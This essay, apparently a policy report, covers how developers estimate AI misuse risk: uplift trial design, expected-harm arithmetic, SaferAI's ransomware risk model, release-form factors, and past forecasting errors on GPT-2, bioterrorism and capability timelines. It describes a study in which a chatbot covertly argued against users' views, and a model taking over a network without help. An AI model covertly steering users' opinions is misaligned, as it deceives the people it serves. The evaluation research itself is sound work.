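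A fixed baseline avoids this. For some of its biological and chemical thresholds, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. California's rule on information from other companies' models has a similar effect. But once models have passed a fixed threshold, nearly every new one will pass it too. The comparison then measures how much risk AI has added in total, not whether withholding a particular model would reduce that risk.

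The baseline should include other developers' models only to the extent that criminals can use them. Open-weight models belong in it, along with any altered versions that people have shared. A closed model that refuses most dangerous requests is not fully available to criminals, so the baseline shouldn't use the best score its developer got with the refusals removed.

The best solution is to use three groups. One has the internet without AI, another has the best model already available to the threat actor, and the third has the new model. A developer can then report how much AI has changed the risk overall and how much this release would add. If the total is high and the addition is small, withholding one model will achieve little, and governments or companies acting together will have to deal with the risk. A trial like Reflection's could have included ten more people with only a search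 engine at little extra cost, although all three groups would still have been too small.

### How the setting changes the answer

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess harmful manipulation, which makes research on persuasion relevant here. Two persuasion studies from 2026 show that the same kind of technology can appear powerful or weak depending on how people encounter it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it by text. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI was more than three times as effective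 as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI's advantage depended on how quickly and how much it could write. Debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while AI wrote almost 300 words at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. A scammer using AI to exchange short text messages might therefore gain less persuasive power per conversation than the main result suggests, but could still hold many more conversations at the same time.

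In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Some people given an ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

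Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects corresponded to 1 and 21 percentage points. According to Velez and colleagues, the main obstacle to covert persuasion was that the subject rarely came up. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40 percent of the people with the covert version never saw the subject mentioned.

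Lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap. If the covert version affected only the 60 percent who saw a mention, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief, and people saw them only two or three times on average. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation before it had time to fade. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later.

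Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. This is reasonable if the threat actor is a company secretly steering its own users, but less convincing if it is a fraudster or a political campaign that can contact people directly and start the conversation. A developer should therefore match the evaluation setting to the risk scenario, and estimate separately how often the persuasive conversation would take place and how much effect it would have.

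### A trial for the ransomware case

A trial for the ransomware scenario would use teams of three, each with one person who can program. All teams would start from one employee's computer on the simulated factory network and try to place the harmless marker file. A computer would record success, so no scorer could favour either group. The comparison teams would have the resources given on the scenario card, which are search engines, criminal forums copied for the exercise, and the other models already available to such a group. A further set of teams without any AI would provide the fixed baseline.

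Each team succeeds or fails as a unit, so the sample size is the number of teams. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 percent takes about 200 teams per group. With three people per team and three groups, that is 600 people per group and 1,800 in all, which few developers could recruit and supervise before a release. They could start with 20 teams per group, enough to detect a rise from 10 to 60 percent. An effect that large is plausible for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a better-protected network without human help, if the comparison teams had no model of similar ability.

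If the small trial finds no clear difference, the developer can rule out only a very large effect, and a doubling remains possible. It could then recruit more teams or compare how far each team got. It could also read the conversations to see whether teams failed because the model gave bad advice or because they didn't follow good advice. A clearer interface or a guide on a criminal forum might fix the second problem within weeks, so the developer should not count on that problem to keep the risk low.

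## From test results to the probability and severity of harm

An uplift trial may show that a model doubles a group's chance of taking over a factory network. The developer still doesn't know how many companies criminals would attack, how often they would succeed on real networks or what their victims would lose. Murray and colleagues describe a model's capabilities as only the source of risk, because the harm also depends on how criminals behave, which targets they choose and what route they take. A developer that measures only capabilities also can't calculate how much its safeguards reduce the risk, so it has no good basis for calling them sufficient.

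### The expected-harm formula

Expected harm is the average harm that a kind of attack would cause, usually over a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The number of attempts is the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each one makes. A model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so the probability of success is a product:

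P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step given success at all earlier steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all groups always complete both while the other half always fail at both. Each step then has an average success rate of 50 percent, and multiplying those averages gives 25 percent. The attack's actual success rate is 50 percent, because every group that completes the first step also completes the second.

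Some steps can be completed in more than one way. A group might get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the company's website. If those routes work 30 and 20 percent of the time, independently of each other, and the group can try both, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent. An analyst who models only one route will underestimate that chance.

Developers also have to define "success" as the event that causes the harm. The last step on the ransomware scenario card is collecting the ransom, which works half the time, but the factory still stops if the company refuses to pay. On the card's figures, the three amateurs have a 3.6 percent chance of locking the firm's files and a 1.8 percent chance of collecting a ransom, so a developer estimating harm needs the 3.6 percent figure.

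### The ransomware calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that small groups without the model make 1,000 attempts a year to extort mid-sized firms. Some of these groups are more skilled than the three amateurs, so on average 5 percent of attempts succeed in locking the firm's files. That makes 50 successful attacks a year, and if each costs the victim $2 million, the harm is $100 million. If the model raises the number of attempts to 1,300 and the success rate to 7 percent, the yearly harm rises to 1,300 × 0.07 × $2 million, or $182 million.

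| Source of the added harm | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | 300 × 5% × $2 million | $30 million |
| Higher success rate on the original attempts | 1,000 × 2% × $2 million | $40 million |
| Higher success rate on the extra attempts | 300 × 2% × $2 million | $12 million |
| Total | | $82 million |

The $12 million arises only because both the number of attempts and the success rate rise. A safeguard that prevented the extra attempts would remove $42 million of the added harm, and one that prevented the higher success rate would remove $52 million. These amounts add up to $94 million, more than the $82 million of added harm, because both include the $12 million.

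Changing one assumption can change the result a lot. If the success rate with the model were 10 percent, total harm would be $260 million and the model would add $160 million, almost twice as much as before. If the rate stayed at 5 percent, the model would add only $30 million.

It would be very hard to determine which figure is right with an uplift trial. For a group with a 10 percent chance of success at the bottleneck, the same relative increase as from 5 to 7 percent would raise that chance to 14 percent. Detecting a change that small would take more than 1,000 teams per group. Trials also can't measure the number of attempts, so a developer has to estimate much of the formula by other means.

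### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for making such estimates, which Murray and colleagues divide into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of actor, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each one makes, the steps of the attack and the damage per success.
3. Estimate a baseline without significant use of AI.
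4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, into a range for annual harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state.

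Its baseline for ransomware against small companies assumes ten criminal groups, each of which has about ten experienced members and attacks 200 companies a year. A group has a 60 percent chance of getting into a network, a 50 percent chance of then running its software there and a 70 percent chance of gaining higher privileges. Further steps reduce the chance of a complete attack to 6.4 percent. Each successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30 percent of victims pay $550,000. Multiplying 10 groups, 200 attacks, 6.4 percent and roughly $0.8 million gives about $102 million in losses a year.

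Published figures for the ransom differed widely, partly because they covered different victims. One source put the average payout to criminals using the LockBit ransomware service at about $5,000 in 2025, while another gave an average payment of $2.73 million for 2024. As a check, the researchers calculated that each criminal would earn about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found plausible. But twice as many attacks with half the success rate would produce the same income, so the check can't confirm either the number of attacks or the success rate.

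Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert.

### From benchmark scores to risk factors

SaferAI chose two benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability, Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. For each step of an attack, the experts estimated how likely a group would be to succeed if it used a model that could do every benchmark task up to a given level of difficulty.

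Some of these links are much more convincing than others. A model that can find flaws in real software could plausibly help someone get into a network. The link between a hacking exercise and the size of a ransom is less clear, and the researchers acknowledge that the ransom may not depend on what either benchmark measures.

The method also assumes that a model that can do a hard task can do all the easier ones. When SaferAI built its estimates, the best available BountyBench result came from an OpenAI programming agent that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The researchers converted this uneven record into an ability to solve the 14 easiest tasks, which made the calculation easier but described the agent's abilities poorly.

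The study's "state of the art" dates from October 2025, when a leading model solved about half of Cybench. Claude Mythos has since solved all of it, so for the factors linked to Cybench, the relevant estimates are now those the study made for a hypothetical model with a perfect score. Cybench also can't be used to compare models that are more capable than a perfect score requires.

### Human and simulated experts

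SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only ransomware against small companies, because that scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of ability. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their estimates.

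They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Some argued that AI would attract few new groups because the main obstacle for newcomers is gaining the trust of an established ransomware operation, rather than anything technical. LockBit, for example, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone using old, publicly available ransomware code. Opponents replied that victims pay criminals who have a reputation for carrying out their threats.

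Some of the answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave an estimate for the case with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of ability.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts. Each was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as a particular kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst. One human expert reviewed the results. On the scenario that both panels assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

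The five simulated experts sometimes predicted that a model would help less than a weaker one, even though it could do all the same tasks and harder ones too. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because they were too similar.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating simulated panels, cites research in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds at forecasting events. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, but nobody has observed the correct value for most of SaferAI's factors. Agreement with human experts is therefore weak evidence that a simulated panel is accurate, since the humans may also be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats it as an open question whether even exceptional forecasters can estimate how much a model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.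 Some workshop participants distrusted simulated panels but still wanted to test them, because people who understand both AI and the relevant danger are scarce and expensive.

### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

SaferAI combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible. It multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual harm, then repeats the process many times. Using one expert at a time means that a person who is pessimistic about several factors stays pessimistic throughout a draw. For ransomware against small companies, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts gave these results:

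| Model available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Model with perfect benchmark scores | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

AI may have made a difference even though the $103 million is very close to the baseline of $102 million, because the two figures are not directly comparable. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. SaferAI measured uplift by comparing averages.

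On that measure, the models of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by a lone amateur. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. In the simulated experts' estimates, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the estimated ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Part of the decrease may therefore be an artefact of the method.

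None of the four main factors consistently accounted for most of the increase. AI increased risk by raising the number of criminals in some scenarios and the success rate or the damage in others. A developer that measured only the success rate would therefore miss much of the risk in some scenarios. AI also did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and describes its results as more useful for comparing scenarios and deciding what to investigate next. The calculations assume that criminals have full access to a model's abilities and that defenders add no new measures in response. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimates.

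### Adjusting for how a developer releases a model

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm a model adds by a factor that depends on how its developer releases it. The factor is 1 for their reference case, a model that anyone can use through an online service. The factors for other kinds of release reflect how many criminals would get access, how much of the model's ability they could use and how likely the developer would be to catch them.

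A July 2026 calculation estimates the damage that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add. It starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime damage and divides that total among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against small and mid-sized companies, it assumes 500,000 attempts a year without AI and 50,000 more with the model. It also assumes that 30 percent of the added attempts succeed and that each success causes $550,000 in damage. The added damage is then $8.25 billion a year for this kind of attack and $67.9 billion for all ten.

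| Form of release | Factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Online service open to anyone | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The same service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use within the company only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Applying Anterola and colleagues' factors for this kind of ransomware would change the $82 million in the invented example to $164 million for an open-weight model, about $48 million with safety filters and $0.4 million with vetted customers. How the model is released would then matter more than whether its success rate is 7 or 10 percent. But Anterola and colleagues chose the factors themselves and present them as targets for audits to check. Nobody has shown that vetting reduces criminals' access this much.

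The calculation also leaves out the uplift to attacks that criminals would have made anyway, because it counts only the harm from extra attempts. In the invented example, it would count $42 million and leave out the $40 million that comes from a higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts. This omission could be large, because established criminals can use AI too.

In other respects the estimate may be too high. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI doesn't help defenders, although about 73 percent of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, against which they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. For attacks on large companies, they used the 60 percent success rate suggested by a simulated network exercise, but multiplying estimates for the separate steps gives only 8.4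 percent.

Anterola and colleagues are most confident that a public release would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Their central estimate would have to be 68 times too high for this conclusion to be wrong. However, the same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the network exercise, so it gives developers little help in deciding which models need stronger safeguards. The $1 billion benchmark also comes from American laws that apply it to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small incidents.

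They therefore propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones, the 32-step network exercise, was distinguishable from zero at a budget of 100 million tokens. To keep one lucky run from triggering the threshold, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to exceed zero. But a single success always meets that requirement. With one success in ten runs, the lower end of a 95 percent interval is about 0.25 percent. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5 percent, for instance, would better guard against lucky runs.

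### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, but decline to put numbers into it. Researchers can use cybercrime records to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how many occur each year, how often they succeed or how much harm they cause.

If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, 30 years without one sets an upper limit averaging one attack a decade, at 95 percent confidence. The same record is also compatible with one attack in a thousand years. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths would be 100,000 a year at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower. The historical record can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

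Test results don't establish how likely or severe harm would be, because no single existing biological test covers the whole chain of steps, has been independently validated and still distinguishes between the best models. Language models help most with information, while the hardest steps have depended mainly on physical work and practical skill. For example, if planning has a 50 percent chance of success and the remaining steps together have a 0.1 percent chance, a model that makes planning certain to succeed raises the overall chance only from 0.05 to 0.1 percent.

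This is less reassuring than it looks because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, an attacker may have several ways to get past a difficult step, and laboratory automation and specialised biological software are making practical skill less of an obstacle. They propose a future threshold based on how much a model helps with the hardest steps, but the expert estimates it needs don't yet exist, so it is sensible that they refuse to publish a number. Developers still can't treat the missing number as zero, because the possible harms include very large ones.

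### Whether such numbers are worth having

Critics argue that calculations like these make guesses look like measurements. The figure of $67.9 billion has three significant digits, although the estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage behind it isn't accurate to even one. SaferAI's range for ransomware against small companies shows the uncertainty better, but the top of the range is almost 200 times the bottom. A manager who saw only the most likely value couldn't tell how uncertain it was.

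An average can also hide the most severe outcome. Expected harm of $160 million a year could mean 80 attacks that cost $2 million each or a 16 percent chance of one $1 billion attack. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their method probably handles rare, extreme losses badly, and suggest modelling them separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

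Supporters of numerical estimates reply that people who avoid numbers still make the same guesses, but hide them. Experts who call an increase in risk "significant" may have very different increases in mind. If one expects 1,050 attempts and another expects 3,000, they can discuss whether newcomers need the trust of an established ransomware group, and someone could then look for evidence on that.

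Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, they should review their estimates. This check works only if the data are specific enough. Worldwide cybercrime totals are too uncertain to reveal even a tenfold increase in SaferAI's baseline for small-company ransomware. Insurers' records of ransomware claims from small companies would be a much better test.

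The argument for explicit numbers is stronger, provided that developers publish their estimate for each factor along with the total. A total of $82 million on its own is only slightly more informative than "moderate", because outsiders can't tell which assumption to challenge.

### Ratings instead of numbers

The EU's Code of Practice accepts estimates given as figures, in words, or as an entry in a grid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers have little guidance on how to present estimates so that they are useful for decisions and still convey the uncertainty. It warns against settling too early on a simplified score, particularly when several interacting scenarios could lead to the harm.

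Ratings are quicker to produce and don't require putting a price on everything. They suit harms such as humiliation or damage to democracy, for which a dollar figure would be largely arbitrary. But people interpret the words differently. One expert may call a 1 percent chance "unlikely" while another uses the same word for 20 percent. Ratings are also hard to combine. A thousand small extortions may add up to a serious harm, but rating each one "minor" doesn't show how serious the total is.

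A developer can reduce these problems by defining each rating. Saeri and colleagues described every level of severity in terms of physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and intangible harm, so their experts had a common reference. Murray and colleagues describe another approach, in which analysts choose from bands of probability and severity that span orders of magnitude. Bands avoid false precision, but a small change can move a risk across a boundary. With bands of $10 million to $100 million and $100 million to $1 billion, the ransomware example would move into the higher band if the success rate rose from 7 to 10 percent.

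The best format depends on the evidence. Ransomware has enough records to justify a numerical range, while a broad band or a defined rating suits a biological attack better. For ransomware, a developer could report that the model would add $30 million to $160 million of harm a year if its success rate were between 5 and 10 percent. It should add that this range assumes exactly 1,300 attempts and $2 million per success, because uncertainty about those figures would widen the range.

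## Where estimates of misuse have gone wrong

Several public predictions about misuse are now old enough to compare with what happened. Some were too high or too early, and others were too low or too late. Developers also left one kind of misuse out of most of their tests, even though people had been doing it for years.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse. Its post *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses, and says that such technologies were making disinformation campaigns cheaper. OpenAI gave no probability or date, and said it was not sure that withholding the model was right. Critics therefore overstate OpenAI's claim when they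 treat the post as a failed prediction of mass disinformation, although the company did act as if the danger might be near.

The evidence in OpenAI's GPT-2 post consisted mainly of the model's writing. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable, and OpenAI hand-picked the published samples. The post included no test of whether the model would help anyone run a disinformation campaign, or of how much cheaper it would be than the human teams and fake accounts that propagandists already used.

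The first version OpenAI made public was 8 percent of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that this allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next smaller version, so releasing it seemed to add little risk.

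The lack of misuse was weak evidence about the original concern, because the public had access only to the smaller versions of GPT-2. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. But other groups had released even larger language models since August 2019, so anyone eager to automate propaganda could have tried. Since 2024, OpenAI's threat reports have described scams and covert influence operations that used far more capable models. The company identified the right misuses in 2019, but probably worried about them several years too early.

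The warning did affect the outcome, since the public had to wait nine months for the full version of GPT-2. OpenAI noted in August 2019 that other organisations, including the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had also held back their large models. These delays may have prevented some early misuse, but they can't explain what happened after November, when anyone could download the full GPT-2 model.

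### The forecast of a terrorist attack by 2013

In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress forecast that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The US Director of National Intelligence publicly agreed, according to the WMD Commission's *The Clock is Ticking* (2009).

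The commission reached its conclusion after six months of deliberations, site visits and interviews with more than 250 people, Government Technology reported. But the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* argues that the commission never explained, in a report of over 100 pages, how this work led to a probability above 50 percent. So outsiders couldn't tell whether the commissioners had estimated how many groups would try, how many would succeed, or neither.

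It was also unclear what would count as an attack in the WMD Commission's forecast. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commissioner Henry Sokolski said the forecast depended on a government estimate that covered anything from an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack to a single letter bomb that killed one or several people.

The deadline passed without an attack. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, found only anthrax hoaxes and a few failed attempts to use the poison ricin. He did not use the FBI's much broader definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which includes any amount of chemical, biological or radiological material.

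One miss doesn't prove that the commission's forecast was unreasonable, because an event with a 51 percent chance fails to happen 49 percent of the time. Suppose an analyst in 2008 had counted two such attacks in the previous 20 years, the Tokyo sarin attack of 1995 and the American anthrax letters of 2001. At that rate of one attack a decade, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, which is not far below the commission's figure. An analyst who counted only attacks with thousands of deaths would have found none and made a much lower estimate.

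The more serious problem was combining the probability of a small attack with the severity of a huge one. The commission's 2009 report repeated the forecast, then described a study in which an anthrax attack could kill more Americans than died in the Second World War. A reader could easily have concluded that an attack on that scale was more likely than not. Someone making the same mistake in an expected-harm calculation would multiply the probability of a letter attack that kills five people by the death toll in the study.

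It is unclear whether the warning prevented the attack. In the year after it was issued, the government reviewed security at laboratories that held dangerous pathogens, and two senators introduced a bill based partly on the commission's advice. But the commission wrote in October 2009 that such actions had not kept pace with the threat, and it restated its forecast the following January (WMD Commission, 2010). Later measures may have helped, but Mauroni doubts that sound policy explains the absence of attacks. He suggests that the campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted terrorists' plans, or that they were never very interested in such weapons or able to use them.

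Graham Allison's forecasts of nuclear terrorism are harder to excuse than a single miss. According to the Cato Institute, he wrote in 1995 that Americans had every reason to expect nuclear terrorism before the end of the decade unless their government took determined action. In 2004, he judged a nuclear attack on America more likely than not within ten years. No such attack happened in either period.

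### When AI would match expert virologists

Specialists have also expected dangerous abilities to arrive much later than they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen after 2030.

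OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, months after the survey. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model on the test scored 43.8 percent, while individual virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. The survey's participants were predicting results on a specific test, so a vague definition can't explain their error.

The delay mattered because the same experts expected much greater risk once AI matched the best team. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached that level. A government that trusted their estimates of both the timing and the risk would have planned for a fivefold increase sometime in the 2030s, even though AI had already matched the best team.

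However, the experts may have overestimated how much the test result would increase the risk. When the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The second survey defined the disaster more broadly, as more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The later group may have thought that answering questions well is weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory, or may not have considered the test.

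### What novices would achieve in a laboratory

The second survey revealed the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial.

| Predicted share of novices who finish the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
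|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| All 77 respondents | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their median predictions were the furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that experts generally predict worse than superforecasters.

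After learning the results, 65 of the respondents reconsidered the risk of a major outbreak. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This modest response seems reasonable, because a trial with so few successes could not rule out a large benefit from AI. The respondents also agreed more closely the second time, but Parry and colleagues had shown them one another's forecasts, so some of that agreement may have come from following the group.

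Respondents also said they would roughly double their estimate of the outbreak risk if a repeat trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. A developer who assumed that harm rises in proportion to laboratory success would have predicted a fivefold increase. The respondents evidently thought other obstacles would remain.

Respondents predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Half of the estimates for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, but that range measures agreement among respondents rather than uncertainty about the result. With 77 people in the AI group, one extra success would raise the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

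The institute's surveys suggest that people underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests and overestimate how much it will help beginners with physical work. Two surveys can't establish a general rule, but they give developers a good reason to forecast test scores and human performance separately.

### Early findings of little uplift

By 2024, several studies, including RAND's, had found that language models gave people little or no measurable help with biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and described it as early-stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and openness. Its conclusion was about the models available at the time.

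People who read such findings as lasting reassurance went beyond the evidence. A set of slides for the California State Assembly describes the claim that uplift was small as "(arguably) true" in early 2024. The slides point out that models had since improved and could now search the web, and that OpenAI had raised its rating of the biological risk. They suggest that models still made too many mistakes and that users had not yet learned to get useful information from them. Either obstacle could shrink even if the criminals and their aims stayed the same.

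Later research supports only part of the slides' concern. Novices with 2025 models did much better on written biology questions, but Active Site found no significant improvement in completing laboratory work. Chan and colleagues also describe a critique of the comfort people take from laboratory results, on the grounds that researchers overstate how much practical skill novices need. The early studies therefore predicted performance on written tasks poorly, and their relevance to physical work is still uncertain.

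### How quickly a result goes out of date

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

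After t months, a time horizon that doubles every d months has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d):

| Age of a test result | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | About 100 times |

Active Site published its results about six months after its trial ended. At the faster rate, time horizons would have more than tripled in that time. METR measures them mostly on software tasks, so this doesn't mean that models had become three times as helpful in a laboratory.

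A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how long to rely on a reassuring result. Suppose the hardest step in taking over the ransomware victim's network would take a professional 40 hours, and the best model available to the criminals has a time horizon of 10 hours. The horizon would have to double twice to reach 40 hours, which would take about seven months at the new rate and 14 months at the old one. The developer should stop relying on the result sooner than that, because the criminals may be satisfied with a model that succeeds less than half the time.

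Even forecasters who follow this work closely have underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of around 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

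It isn't clear whether Cotra's correction made her forecast more accurate. By November, METR's estimates for public models had reached 27 hours, much closer to her original forecast than to her revised one. But METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so a model with a 27-hour horizon on them might have scored higher on the old ones. The February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the old tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Forecasters who adjust sharply to one surprising result may overcorrect an estimate that was too low.

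Forecasts for hacking have become outdated as quickly as Cotra's forecast for software engineering. In December 2025, SaferAI treated a perfect Cybench score as hypothetical, but a model achieved one within a year. If AISI had run its Zero Energy test only on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the result would have been misleading by August, when OpenAI was evaluating the much more capable GPT-6 Astra.

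In January, METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, he finds that the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

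A gap of that size would matter a great deal for estimating what criminals can do today, but it wouldn't by itself make results go out of date more slowly. An ability that starts 33 times lower but doubles equally fast still grows tenfold in a year. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, is relevant to how quickly results go out of date. A developer should therefore treat 3.6 months as a reason to schedule frequent retests, and use them to measure how fast the relevant ability is improving.

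### Sexualised images of real people

Developers had ample warning that people would use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent of them as nonconsensual pornography. Much of the public debate nevertheless concerned politics. In its GPT-2 announcement that year, OpenAI mentioned deepfakes as a reason for people to be more sceptical of what they see online.

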